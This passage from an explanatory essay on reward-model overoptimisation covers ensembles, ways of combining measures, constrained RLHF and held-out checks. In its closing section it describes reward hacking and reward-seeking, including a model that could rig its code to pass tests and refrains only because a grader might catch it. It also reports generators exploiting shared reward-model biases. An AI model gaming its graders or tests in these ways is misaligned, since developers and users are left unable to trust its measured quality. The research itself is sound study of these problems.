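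An ensemble combines the scores of several models into one. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimisation. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

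These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different initial training each chose the best of 16 texts, they disagreed more than half the time. The human comparisons left the correct scores for many texts undetermined, and each reward model scored those texts differently.

Averaging several reward models helped, as expected, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. They used their largest reward models for best-of-n selection of summaries of Reddit posts, then had a still larger reward model compare the selected summaries with the generator's ordinary output. The larger model preferred the selected summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen them, 87.3% for an ensemble of five that shared their initial training, and 90% for an ensemble of five trained separately from the start. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's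 scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of models trained separately from the start.

But the ensembles did not stop the generators from exploiting errors that all five members shared. Lists made up roughly 8% of the answers in one set of human comparisons, and people did not prefer them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the generator's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided errors in the figures.

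Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline texts but may extrapolate in the same direction when a text is unlike anything in their training data. Optimisation pushes a generator towards such texts. If the members then agree, their agreement looks like certainty, and even a rule that penalises disagreement does not lower the score.

An earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reached a more optimistic conclusion. But like the study by Gao and colleagues, it used a "gold" reward model in place of people, so it could not reveal errors that reward models learn from people.

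Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved both halves of this pattern. As an ensemble grows, training against it approaches the result of training against a perfect reward, provided the members' errors are unbiased. If the members share errors, the exploitation persists. The reason lies in the best solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, under which

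new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.25 and a reward model gives a bad text 1 point too many. The error multiplies that text's weight by e⁴, or about 55. If only one of five models makes the error, the average is 0.2 too high and the factor is e^0.8, or about 2.2. If all five make it, the factor is 55 again. Strengthening the penalty to β = 1 would cut the factor to 2.7, but it would also weaken the push towards texts that deserve a high score.

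### Measures that fail in different ways

Star ratings, pairwise votes and thumbs-up buttons all record someone's immediate impression, so length, formatting, confidence or flattery can raise all of them. Reward models trained on these judgements learn the same preferences. A developer who combines a public vote, a user rating and a reward model may therefore be using three versions of the same measure, with correlated errors.

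A confident tone may make readers feel well informed, but it doesn't help them pass a comprehension test. An expert with no time limit can look up a suspicious quotation that a hurried evaluator would let through. Measures of real outcomes depend even less on first impressions. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, shoppers gave two chatbots nearly equal ratings, but those who used one of them ended up with far worse purchases.

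Comprehension tests, expert judgements and later outcomes have faults too. A tedious text can do well on a comprehension test by repeating the tested facts until readers remember them. Experts have their own tastes, and a good plan can fail months later through bad luck. But these errors have different causes from errors in first impressions, so the two should coincide less often than errors with a shared cause. An independent measure is still no use if it has hardly any connection with quality, and adding eye movements to surprisal improved predictions of a text's score only slightly.

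An evaluator can check directly whether measures share errors. The evaluator scores a sample of texts on every measure and obtains a careful verdict on each text, such as an untimed expert's. Once the scores and verdicts are on the same scale, subtracting the verdict from each score estimates that measure's error, and the evaluator can see whether the errors rise and fall together. The sample should include texts from the optimised generator. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared a bias towards lists, but nobody could have detected it in the original answers because lists were rare there.

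### Averages, worst scores and limits

The rule for combining scores can determine which answer ranks first. In an invented example, three answers have scores out of 10 for enjoyment and accuracy.

| Answer | Enjoyment | Accuracy | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |

A has the highest average score, and B has the highest minimum score. C wins if the evaluator requires a score of at least 5 for accuracy and then picks the most enjoyable of the remaining answers.

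Averaging works well when the measures are noisy readings of the same quality, because high and low errors partly cancel. It is a poor way to combine measures of different qualities, because a wrong answer can still get a high average score by being very enjoyable.

Taking the worst score prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another. But the result then depends on whichever measure is harshest or happens to score too low by chance, and the scores must be on a common scale. Reward models lack one, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss that pulled each pair's scores towards zero before they could compare the reward models. Even then, they found that taking the worst score generally did worse than the alternatives, while the plain average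 was usually the best or close to it. Their reward models were all estimating the same preference, which suits averaging.

Limits on each score are more flexible and can be maximums or minimums. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for each score's proxy point, the level at which it stops being a useful guide. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for overlap with the real reply and another for matching its purpose, such as asking a question. As either score rose, an average of other automatic measures of text quality first improved and then declined.

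The proxy points also depend on each other, because training on one score changes the other. The best combination of the two scores differed from the pair of peaks that the researchers found by raising one score at a time, so a developer who sets each limit separately may get both wrong.

To keep the scores near their targets, Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training. In simplified form, for an exact target, the rule is

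new weight = old weight + η × (target − current score),

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 10 and a target of 0.48, a score of 0.44 raises the weight by 0.4. If the score later overshoots to 0.50, the weight falls by 0.2, and it can become negative and push the score back down. With a minimum in place of a target, the weight cannot fall below zero, so the score may keep drifting upwards as the generator improves on something else. In the versions with a minimum or an exact target for each score, the generator otherwise stays as close as possible to its starting point.

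Moskovitz and colleagues report that limits improved results in the final evaluation. However, finding the limits requires repeated checks against the target quality during training, and they used automatic measures instead of people for these checks. Human raters would make the checks expensive, though still cheaper than having people judge every text. A limit also only stops a generator from pushing a measure too far, so the generator can still reach the required level by a trick.

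Later work has kept the idea. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version that replaces the two simple scores with a learned reward model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training with one main objective and minimum levels for the others. With this method, the weights and the generator can keep changing in response to each other without settling, a problem the paper addresses. Some earlier convergence guarantees covered only the average over a training run, but a developer wants to release the final model.

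### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer can also leave one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. In the example with independent errors, selecting by the average of two measures gives a winner with a quality of 2.05 but a score of about 3.1. Selecting by one measure and holding back the other lowers the winner's quality to about 1.8, but the held-back measure then gives an accurate score on average, as fresh raters would.

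The held-out measure must have different errors from the measure used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. They then used one reward model to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores diverged as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built from language models with the same initial training, so the gap between their scores may understate the over-optimisation.

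Eisenstein and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Their main judge was trained on the same human comparisons as their ensembles of reward models. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. PaLM 2 may share other biases with the reward models, and no people judged the outputs.

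Repeated use gradually turns a held-out measure into a training signal. Suppose a check wrongly passes a bad version 10% of the time, and a developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes. After ten bad versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Without training on the check, the developer has still selected for its errors. Using new texts and new evaluators in each round reduces selection for chance errors, but not for errors that every evaluator shares. The check also has to be able to stop a release, which the testers' unease before the GPT-4o update did not do.

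### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training on many measures may also change how a generator earns its reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could rig its code to pass the tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. Adding a second grader could improve behaviour in this way, but the improvement might last only as long as the model expects cheating to be caught.

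Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

Training on many tasks can favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work on only one task. In a hypothetical case where a model makes 10,000 attempts at one task, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If it instead makes 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, each such trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while reward-seeking can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts. This assumes that what the model learns on one task carries over to others. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with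 an earlier and simpler theoretical model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In its calculations, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough.

Variety also helps because narrow shortcuts fail in some of the tasks. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right, which would have failed if the coin had been moved around. Varied training favours useful general skills, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, for example, carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. However, reward-seeking works in any task that has a grader, so variety doesn't make it fail the way it does narrow shortcuts.

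The prediction is about varied training, and averaging two scores on the same task adds little variety. It is more relevant to a developer who grades code with tests, stories with a reward model and advice with users' ratings, because a model trained this way can score higher by identifying which grader is in use.

Evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed its grader more closely at later stages of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its behaviour towards a grader's preferences by 33% on average before the researchers trained it to reward-hack and by 86% afterwards. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) repeated the o3 test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and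 after training on tasks that a program can check. None of these tests varied only the number of measures, so they don't show whether adding measures makes reward-seeking more likely.
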